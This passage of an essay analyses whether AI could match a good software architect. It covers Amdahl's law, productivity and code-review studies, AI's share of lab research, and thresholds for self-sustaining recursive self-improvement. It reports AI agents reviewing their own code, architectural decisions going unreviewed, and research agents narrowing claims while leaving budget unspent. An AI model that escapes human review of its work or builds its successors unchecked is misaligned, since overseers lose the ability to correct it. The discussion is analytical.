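The forecasts are also not independent. Cotra works at METR, Jurkovic contributed to METR's November update, and Greenblatt borrows definitions from both Cotra and the AI Futures Project. When a new METR report prompts several of these forecasters to revise their forecasts at once, their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

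### From junior engineer to architect in a year

Kevin Weil, then an executive at OpenAI, reportedly said in 2025 that a coding agent could go from junior engineer to architect in a year. This comes closer to naming the architect level than any of the forecasts above. The claim is hard to refute if it means only that this was possible, but as a prediction it was about half right.

The coding part of the forecast held up well. Within roughly a year, agents had written a C compiler, and MirrorCode showed one rebuilding in hours a program that would take an engineer weeks, a pace no junior engineer matches.

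The record on design is much weaker. Experts liked o3's plans for two small systems after it had seen a worked example. But models did badly in SlopCodeBench, where the requirements kept growing, and often chose the worse direction in Pan and colleagues' test of judgement. Without a blind comparison against working architects, neither Weil's supporters nor his critics can cite a direct result in their favour.

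The remark also applies a human career path to AI agents. A junior engineer becomes an architect after years of maintaining systems and learning from the ones that turned out badly, and by then is usually a strong programmer too. Agents became strong programmers without that experience, so their progress in coding is a poor guide to how soon they will design well. A safer prediction would have been "junior engineer to senior programmer".

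## What would change in software engineering

A company whose agents already write code quickly and cheaply has little to gain from faster coding. An AI system that matched an above-average architect would speed up design instead, and its decisions would also affect how much work everyone else has to do.

### Amdahl's law for a software team

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. The formula named after him applies to any process in which some of the work gets faster and the rest doesn't:

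speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a team needs 100 days to produce a new version of the ticket service. It spends 40 days on coding, 20 on design and 40 on everything else, such as talking to promoters, reviewing, testing and running the service. If coding becomes ten times faster, the job takes 64 days and the speed-up is about 1.6. If design becomes ten times faster too, p is 60%, the job takes 46 days and the speed-up is about 2.2. Even instant design and coding would only raise the speed-up to 2.5, because the other 40 days remain.

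The gain from faster design depends on how much of the work is design. In this table, coding always takes 40% of the original time.

| Design's share of the work | Speed-up, coding ten times faster | Speed-up, design ten times faster too | Extra gain from design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.56 | 1.68 | 8% |
| 10% | 1.56 | 1.82 | 16% |
| 20% | 1.56 | 2.17 | 39% |
| 30% | 1.56 | 2.70 | 73% |

Speeding up design saves a larger share of a project's total time once coding is fast. If coding still took 40 days, speeding up the 20 days of design would have made the team only 22% faster.

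The formula's main weakness here is that it treats the other 40 days as fixed. If hasty designs and a large volume of code raised them to 60, the job would take 66 days, longer than with fast coding alone. If good designs cut them to 30, it would take 36. Architect level is defined by quality, which matters at least as much as speed in this example.

At present someone usually has to supply the design. In a small test, *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a list of features with no guidance on architecture. The model built every feature but used a flat structure in which all the parts shared one data store. A judge scored the results 5.08 on average, against 8.42 when the prompt also described an architecture. There were only three trials with each prompt, and the scores differed most on how well the code followed the intended architecture, which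 the first prompt hadn't described. The test shows that the model won't produce a particular design without being given it, but its own design might have been adequate.

*Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on two systems, describes how agents reduced the effort of routine coding while developers spent more of their time specifying the architecture and checking that the code followed it. Rules that kept customers' data separate needed systematic checks and manual enforcement. If this is typical, design and checking already take a larger share of the work than they used to.

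### What limits output now

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of one company, a mid-sized business software firm. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told its engineers to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The researchers obtained records of AI use and 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2026.

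The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise came from changes that affected everyone, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI with other developers' output in the same months. Their preferred estimate from this comparison is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46, a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave average increases of only 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level.

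People didn't simply cut the same work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

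By a rough calculation, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved many more without comment. The company therefore kept its output rising partly by relaxing human review. Reverts didn't become more common, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but not against slower damage to the design.

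He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, with many new projects and no limit on AI spending. Their study also lacked random assignment, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure what the code is worth.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed over 30 weeks. Developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

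To explain the drop, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain of stages, from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. Each stage combines the output of the one before with human effort. Their best fit has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort. If one stage's output rises by a factor A and people put in the same effort at the next stage, that stage's output rises by a factor of:

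(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the output of one stage raises the output of the next by 43%. An unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by only 59% and, after all five steps, the number of releases by about 9%. Doubling the number of pull requests, which are two steps from a release, would raise releases by 25%.

These calculations predict smaller gains than Amdahl's law because they assume that time saved at one stage can't be spent on later ones. Demirer and colleagues also fitted the model to autocomplete alone, and agents did better in the middle of the chain than it predicted. They take this as a sign that agents already help with later stages, so the bottleneck may be moving.

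The 30% figure also has weaknesses. It excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release. Developers may also adopt tools when they are about to be busy. People who took up Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits in the long run.

The gain is smaller still in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps got no more total use in their first three months than earlier months' apps had. Customers may not want the extra apps, or may not have found them yet. Demirer and colleagues had no data on software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses.

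Neither study separates design from other work, so neither shows that a shortage of good architects limits output. At He and colleagues' company, an AI architect that gave the same reviewers more designs would have lengthened the review queue. Designs that needed less review and rework would have helped more.

### If rewriting is cheap

Architecture consists of decisions that are hard to change, so anything that makes them easier to change should reduce the need for architects. Suppose two extra weeks of design work lower the chance of a serious mistake from 30% to 10%, and repairing the mistake takes 20 weeks. The design work saves four weeks of repairs on average, so it is worth doing. If agents cut the repair to two weeks, the design work saves only two days. A company would then do better to build something, see what goes wrong and build it again.

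The opposing argument is that changing a design decision involves more than rewriting code. Programs also store data, other companies' systems connect to them, and people learn to use them. If half of the 20-week repair is not coding, making coding ten times faster still leaves 11 weeks of work, and the design work still saves slightly more time than it takes. When code is easier to produce, people also write more programs, and some of them will depend on the mistaken decision. If that doubled the non-coding work in the repair, the same design work would save more than four weeks, more than it saved before agents arrived.

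The ticket service has decisions of both kinds. The last row assumes that another company makes the stadium's turnstiles.

| Decision | What agents could redo quickly | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Which language the waiting room uses | All of the code | Very little, if good tests describe what it does |
| How the database stores seats | The code and a program to convert the data | Converting live data without losing or double-selling a seat |
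| Whether places in line are anonymous | The check for a signed pass | Registering fans in advance, replacing lost passes and changing the sales calendar |
| What a ticket's barcode contains | The code that issues tickets | Updating the turnstiles and replacing tickets already sold |

The Bun port belongs in the first row because the existing program already defined what the new one should do. The port is strong evidence that moving a program to another language now takes much less work, but it provides no evidence about the turnstiles.

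Ghimire and Damian list rules from real projects' context files that describe unfinished moves away from old code. One project told its agents not to use a library of interface components because "we are actively removing it". The code had 132 forbidden uses of the library when the developers wrote the rule and 74 when the researchers last checked. Another project banned a standard data-encoding package from its business code, but all 107 uses were still there. A third project was phasing out an old package, and all 21 uses of it also remained.

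If agents could make such replacements with almost no human effort, these three projects could have finished them, since all had set up instructions for agents. But the researchers typically had only about two months of history to study, and the teams may have had more urgent work. The cases show that teams don't automatically rewrite their systems when rewriting becomes easy.

He and colleagues found a similar contrast between old and new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Past decisions may be hindering the agents in older projects, but the newer projects also used more modern technology, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

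The case for rewriting is convincing when a decision affects only a program's internals and good tests exist, so architects could reasonably spend less time on those decisions. The case for careful design holds for decisions that involve stored data, outside systems or people's habits, and these decisions matter more as more programs depend on them. The valuable skill is then telling the two kinds of decision apart before launch. For example, the anonymous waiting room looked like an internal detail, but the promoters later wanted to know who was in it.

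When code takes little time and money to write, architects can also choose between designs by building and testing them. For an online sale, a team could build one version that admits every buyer at once and another that holds buyers in a waiting room, simulate the sale with each, and keep the better one. However, the simulation would include bots only if somebody thought to add them.

### Who would check the designs

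If an AI system designs better than most of its reviewers, the usual practice of having a more experienced person approve the work no longer makes sense. That practice is already partly breaking down. Ghimire and Damian cite Konrad and colleagues, who argue that agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews. According to *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026), Konrad's group calls this "vibe architecting" and showed that rewording a prompt could produce a structurally different system for the same task. A manager who asks for a "fast" waiting room and one who asks for a "fair" one might get different architectures without either knowing there was a choice.

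The same paper tested two architectures of its own. Instructions to the coding agent changed the structure of only one, but an AI reviewer changed both. Adding an AI reviewer may therefore create more design decisions to check.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that people shouldn't look for architectural problems in individual code changes. It says human reviewers mostly notice surface defects and style, and that design documents, decision records and dedicated architecture reviews protect a system's structure better. This is sensible if the documents are accurate and specific enough to check the code against.

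Ghimire and Damian's results suggest that many architecture documents are inaccurate, since some of the dependency rules they tested were already false when developers wrote them. Only 115 of the 3,346 projects had a dependency rule that a program could test, and about half of the sentences that stated a dependency rule couldn't be checked against the code. A closer look at 40 rules that had passed the automatic checks found violations of five. A reviewer who compared an AI system's design with documents like these would often be comparing it with the design the team wanted rather than the one it built.

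*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers across 278,790 code review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments proposed improvements to the code or pointed out defects. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked why the author had done something, discussed tests and explained how the project worked. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers.

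The share of suggestions that developers adopt is an imperfect measure of quality, because developers may ignore good advice from a machine and AI reviewers make many more suggestions. The conversations also end in November 2025, and because they concern particular lines of code, they would leave out most discussion of architecture. But a reviewer would find out that the line is anonymous by asking why, and the AI reviewers seldom asked.

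*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that a person had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found much higher review rates among 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Reviewers also use AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of surveyed developers used it to understand what they were reviewing or to guide their review.

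More human review wouldn't necessarily help if the system were the better designer. Suppose it disagrees with a reviewer about 100 decisions and is right about 80 of them. Always following the system would lead to 20 mistakes, compared with 80 from always following the reviewer. The reviewer improves the result only by identifying the cases where the system is wrong, and general experience may not be enough for that. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had accepted.

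A reviewer is most likely to be right when they have information the system lacks, so it would make sense to have the system list the assumptions behind each design and show them to the people who can judge them. Even though the promoters can't assess a database, they can see that the assumption "nobody will need to know who is in line" is wrong. This check won't catch assumptions that the system makes but fails to identify.

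The company could also test designs by their results, using surprise requirements. It could have a rival company's model look for faults, which would be more independent than much current practice. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code. The company could also try a new design at one small venue before using it everywhere. These checks would catch many ordinary mistakes, but they would all miss a flaw that takes five years to appear.

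Human attention would be most useful on decisions that agents can't easily reverse. A reviewer with time for three careful reviews a month should spend one on the barcode format rather than on the waiting room's programming language.

### Work for architects and junior engineers

Studies disagree about which developers gain most from AI. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?*, the dataset behind a paper by Daniotti and colleagues, covers over 30 million sets of code changes by 160,000 developers. Nearly all of the gain in output went to experienced programmers, and early-career programmers had no significant gain. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gain was 27% for engineers below senior level and 42% for senior engineers, but the differences between levels could be due to chance. Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers, though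 some of those developers may be very experienced.

The differences could come from the tools or the setting. He et al. studied a company that encouraged everyone to use the newest agents. The larger dataset covers many kinds of developers, and the estimated overall increase in their output from AI is only 3.6%.

The available evidence on architects is about tasks. Participants in the focus group for *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) said they used AI to write decision records, explore alternative designs and analyse old systems. They also stressed the need to write detailed specifications before agents start coding, and reported that agents struggle when starting from an empty project. This suggests that coding agents currently create work for people who can design. But an AI system at architect level would do the same work, so today's demand is a poor guide to what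 would happen once such a system existed.

In a study by He and colleagues, managers had the largest gain of any group, 86%, perhaps because AI let people who had written little code contribute again. Architects who had moved away from programming might also return to it, and the jobs of architect and programmer would then overlap more.

None of these studies estimates the effect on hiring or pay, and a change in productivity alone doesn't determine it. If each engineer produces twice as much, a company needs the same number of engineers only if it wants twice as much software. Use of new apps has been flat, which suggests that consumers don't yet want that much more software, but this doesn't show what banks, hospitals and ticket companies want from the systems that architects look after.

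A company might also cut back on junior engineers because agents can do their tasks, and find years later that it has trained too few architects. Code review is one of the ways juniors learn, and at He and colleagues' company people now write comments on a smaller share of the code. The study didn't measure whether juniors there are learning less. If AI systems reach architect level soon, a company may need fewer human architects, but it will still need some people who understand its systems well enough to question the designs.

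## What would change in AI research

AI companies depend on large, complicated software, so an AI system that designed software well would help them build its successors. This could set off very rapid progress if better design gave researchers better tools, those tools let them run more experiments, and the experiments led to more capable AI that designed even better tools. How much progress sped up would depend on how much of each gain carried over to the next step.

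### Where software design enters the work

AI research consists roughly of engineering, choosing ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats engineering, which includes writing code and setting up infrastructure, as one of two broad categories of work in building a leading model. A software architect's decisions matter most in engineering. AI researchers also use the word "architecture" for the arrangement of calculations inside a model, but choosing that arrangement is part of choosing research ideas, and being good at dividing software into parts doesn't make someone good at that.

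Suppose a laboratory needs a platform that assigns chips to experiments, restarts the ones that crash and stores the results. The platform's architect decides, among other things, what it records about each experiment. If it records the settings but not the exact version of the training data, nobody may notice until a year later, when a researcher asks why two experiments with the same settings gave different results. The laboratory then has to run them again. Like the anonymous waiting room, the platform works at launch but falls short when people need something new from it.

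A good platform also gets more useful results from the same chips. If chips stand idle 30% of the time and 10% of experiments fail for technical reasons, the laboratory gets useful results from 63% of the computing it pays for. A redesign that cut idle time to 10% and failures to 5% would raise that to about 86%, so the laboratory could complete 36% more experiments. These gains are limited, since even a perfect platform would allow only 59% more experiments than the original. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the similar example of low-level code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which can be improved by at most a factor of two.

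In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt sorts AI research tasks by whether they are easy to check and need no new ideas. The last column of this table applies the definition of architect level to his list.

| Task | Easily checked? | What architect-level AI would add |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification | Yes | Little that good coding agents can't already do |
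| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes | Tools that stay usable when the research changes |
| Testing prompts and scaffolds on a good, cheap benchmark | Yes | A better platform for the tests |
| Making some AI products run more efficiently | Yes | Better trade-offs between speed, cost and reliability |
| Building environments in which models practise tasks for rewards | Perhaps | The software, but not the choice of tasks |
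| Collecting and processing data | Perhaps | The software, but not the choice of data |
| Optimising a full-scale training run | Mostly no | Much of the design, though testing it is expensive |
| Thinking of ideas, setting up experiments, interpreting results | Mostly no | Nothing directly |

Changes to full-scale training runs are hard to check because a small trial may not show whether they are correct or save time. Some changes also affect what the model learns. For example, engineers can save time by letting parts of the system run without waiting for one another, but they then need to know how much this harms the model.

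Greenblatt isn't very confident about how much of today's AI research falls into the rows where work is easy to check. Architect-level AI would let agents do more of the work in the rows about tools, data and training runs, which involves weighing one quality against another, but someone else would still have to do the work in the last row.

### The engineering worked and the research didn't

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can handle that last row by giving them the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it started with. An agent running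 Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own model use and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the submissions, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for problems such as a bug in the scaffold. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

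Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas had been reasonable and resembled the authors' early approaches, but the agents dropped them after tests that were too small to show whether they worked. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a direction after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours, then didn't change direction in the remaining 110. AI reviewers kept telling both agents that their drafts weren't good enough. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

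The code they left behind was scattered across many folders and lacked clear, reusable parts, which Kirgis and colleagues say is also common in academic research. An architect-level AI would have organised it better, but both papers would still have failed because the authors objected to the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. No human researcher tried the same questions in six days, so a person might have failed too. But lack of time is a poor explanation for the failures, because the AI left budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. That model spent its full $3,000 in just over two days, but it still ran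 experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest public model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

Greenblatt's trial on a different AI research task suggests that agents need good ideas even when their results are easy to check. The agent had to improve something people had already optimised well, and a score showed whether it was succeeding. Greenblatt tentatively thinks it made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. It spent most of its effort on small adjustments, and it was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which deserved more time.

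Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The two results are compatible if agents make good individual decisions but fail to notice, over several days, that the whole project needs a new start. An architect also needs to notice when to start again, since systems often have to outlive their original plan.

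### What the laboratories report about themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic published the best-known measure of AI's part in AI research. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning Claude at least did large portions of it under close direction, but none was at level 5.

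Anthropic based the measurement on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. The exact figure is doubtful because Claude was the judge, but the rise from under 1% to 26% is harder to dismiss if Anthropic used the same method throughout.

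The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still spend time supervising the work it does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. More recently, in November, METR, which is outside the company, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

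OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks of a few days' length while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. A system that often needs help can still be well worth having, but OpenAI measured the agents together with the people who helped them.

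| Finding | Who reported it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of AI research and development | Anthropic | Claude models' ratings of the company's tasks |
| Researchers are about four times as productive with Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Staff's own estimates |
| Engineers merge about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024 | Anthropic | The company's count |
| Mythos Preview makes the better research decision 64% of the time | Anthropic | The company's comparison |
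| Agents work as a "research intern" | OpenAI | The company's measurements |
| Coding agents' share of research computing grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI | The company's measurements |
| Technical workers are 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI | METR | Workers' own estimates |
| Agents' papers on two research questions were rejected | Kirgis and colleagues | Grades from the original authors |

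The companies produced the first six figures themselves, and outsiders can't easily check them. The productivity estimates are the least reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. The computing figure shows that OpenAI values its coding agents, but it doesn't show what OpenAI gets from them.

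Several of the figures also measure code output rather than discoveries. Eight times as much merged code doesn't bring eight times as many discoveries, and human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. An AI architect could ease the constraint by producing changes that need less review, but only if people trusted its designs.

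### When progress would feed on itself

If AI doubled the pace of a company's research and the pace then stayed constant, the company would reach every milestone sooner, but the acceleration would not be self-sustaining. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the pace keeps rising even when the company adds no people or chips.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the simplest case, in which AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better AI adds research effort, but each improvement is harder to find than the last because the easy ones come first. Progress therefore accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the quality of AI software, which is roughly how much a laboratory can do with a given amount of computing.

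Suppose AI software has been doubling in quality every six months, and research effort has had to double every nine months to sustain that pace. Each doubling of effort has then brought one and a half doublings of quality. If AI takes over the research, each doubling of software quality also doubles the research effort. Effort then doubles every six months, which is faster than a steady pace requires, so progress speeds up. If a steady pace had required effort to double every four months, progress would gradually slow down instead.

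The six months is Forethought's own estimate for language models. It is about halfway between two other estimates, eight months for training efficiency and four for running costs. Forethought concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so the condition probably holds. But it measures effort by counting human researchers. Laboratories have also bought far more chips for experiments, and if those count as effort, each unit of effort has achieved less than Forethought's measure implies.

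Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by a METR researcher, count chips as part of research effort. They assume that both research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms roughly triple each year, which puts the return at the threshold of one doubling of efficiency for each doubling of effort.

They also drop the assumption that AI does all the research, so they have to ask how much a better model adds to it. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, those points must at least double research effort. With continuous compounding, that is about 15% more research productivity per point.

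One estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If the first model did not raise research productivity and the second quadrupled it, as Anthropic's staff estimated for Mythos Preview, each point raised productivity by about 9%. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then raise research effort by just under 50%, about half of what the condition requires. To meet the condition over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

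So Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They call the calculation very rough, and the answer is sensitive to what goes in. They cite three estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and using each in turn, with research effort still tripling every year, moves the threshold a long way:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per index point |
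|---|---|---|
| 3 times | The initial stage of training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of development | 13% |
| 10 times | All of development | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a 9% gain per point would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of METR's survey range, would give only about 4% per point, below the threshold in every row. Research effort has also probably grown faster since laboratories began running coding agents at scale, which would raise the threshold.

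An average over 16 points can also obscure a recent change. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 20% and the next eight brought it to four times the original level, the recent gain would be about 15% per point, close to the threshold. For these reasons, the estimate is good evidence against a feedback loop that has been strong since early 2025, but weaker evidence about the last few months of the period.

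*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition and compares it to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round. The speed of progress doesn't show whether the number is above 1. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because a company is buying many more chips. The number can also pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates, just as an outbreak can begin to spread while there are still few patients.

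### Whether chips set the limit

Researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If a shortage of chips limits a laboratory's research, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

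Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a week, and one in 20 leads to an improvement. It would get five improvements a week, even if it had another 10,000 ideas. The redesigned platform described earlier would let the same chips run 136 experiments, for nearly seven improvements. If researchers instead chose ideas that worked one time in ten, the original 100 experiments would produce ten improvements. In this example, better judgement about research helps more than better software, and the gains from it could grow further.

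Forethought replies that the number of experiments could grow even if the number of chips doesn't. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same chips could do more and more of both. More efficient training would also help with another obstacle, the months it can take to train each new generation of models.

That reply is weaker if better algorithms depend on having more chips. A study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability is the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality counts only up to the amount of computing. With 100 units of computing, raising quality from 50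 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory buys more chips.

In practice, laboratories keep buying more chips. More capable AI brings in more money, which pays for more computing, and the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This is also a feedback loop, but a slower one, because somebody has to make the chips and supply the power. Local opposition can slow it further, and stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

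A laboratory could also get around much of the compute limit by learning more from each experiment. Greenblatt thinks AI systems would speed up research massively if they used expensive resources more efficiently than people do. But he equates doing this better than the top human experts with having research taste at least as good as theirs. Scarcer compute therefore makes judgement more important, because each badly chosen experiment uses up a larger share of it.

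Nobody knows how far extra labour can make up for missing chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate this from changes in relative prices, which they consider inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone led to almost no extra progress, the objection would be strong. The answers would be opinions, but from people who make this trade-off every week.

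### What the architect level alone would bring

If AI systems designed software as well as an above-average architect but were no better at research than they are now, AI companies would have more reliable training systems and experiment platforms that are easier to change, and they would waste less computing. Their researchers would spend less time dealing with problems in their tools. These gains could matter a good deal to a company that spends billions on chips. But each system would improve this way only once, and after that, choosing experiments would slow research more than it did before.

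Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Progress looks explosive for a while and then stalls, as Amdahl's law would predict, unless AI also learns to improve the parts of the work that now limit progress.

To keep accelerating, a laboratory would need AI that also chooses and interprets experiments well, returns to research that don't shrink too quickly, and either more chips or ways of doing more with the ones it has. Architect-level AI only helps a laboratory do more with its existing chips, by cutting waste. If design judgement and research judgement develop together, AI that reaches the architect level might also have much of the research judgement needed, but then most of the acceleration would come from that research judgement.

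AI research might also accelerate before AI systems match an above-average architect. Cunningham and colleagues consider what they call a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms and other easily checked tasks but lags at messier work. Greenblatt gives a deliberately absurd example in which AI can do easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but is no better than today at anything else. He thinks AI research would still speed up massively, probably by some new route. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR likewise faults the company for overlooking how much research could speed up before AI fully automates it.

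People may also choose to slow the loop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches, Amodei wants every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days. The commentary objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt as safety research.

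For a laboratory that finished a new model every three months, a 14-day delay would take up about 15% of the cycle, and a delay of 60 to 90 days would take up most or all of it. Its researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they would lose only the benefit of the new model's improvement at research. Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate that improvement from a staff survey.
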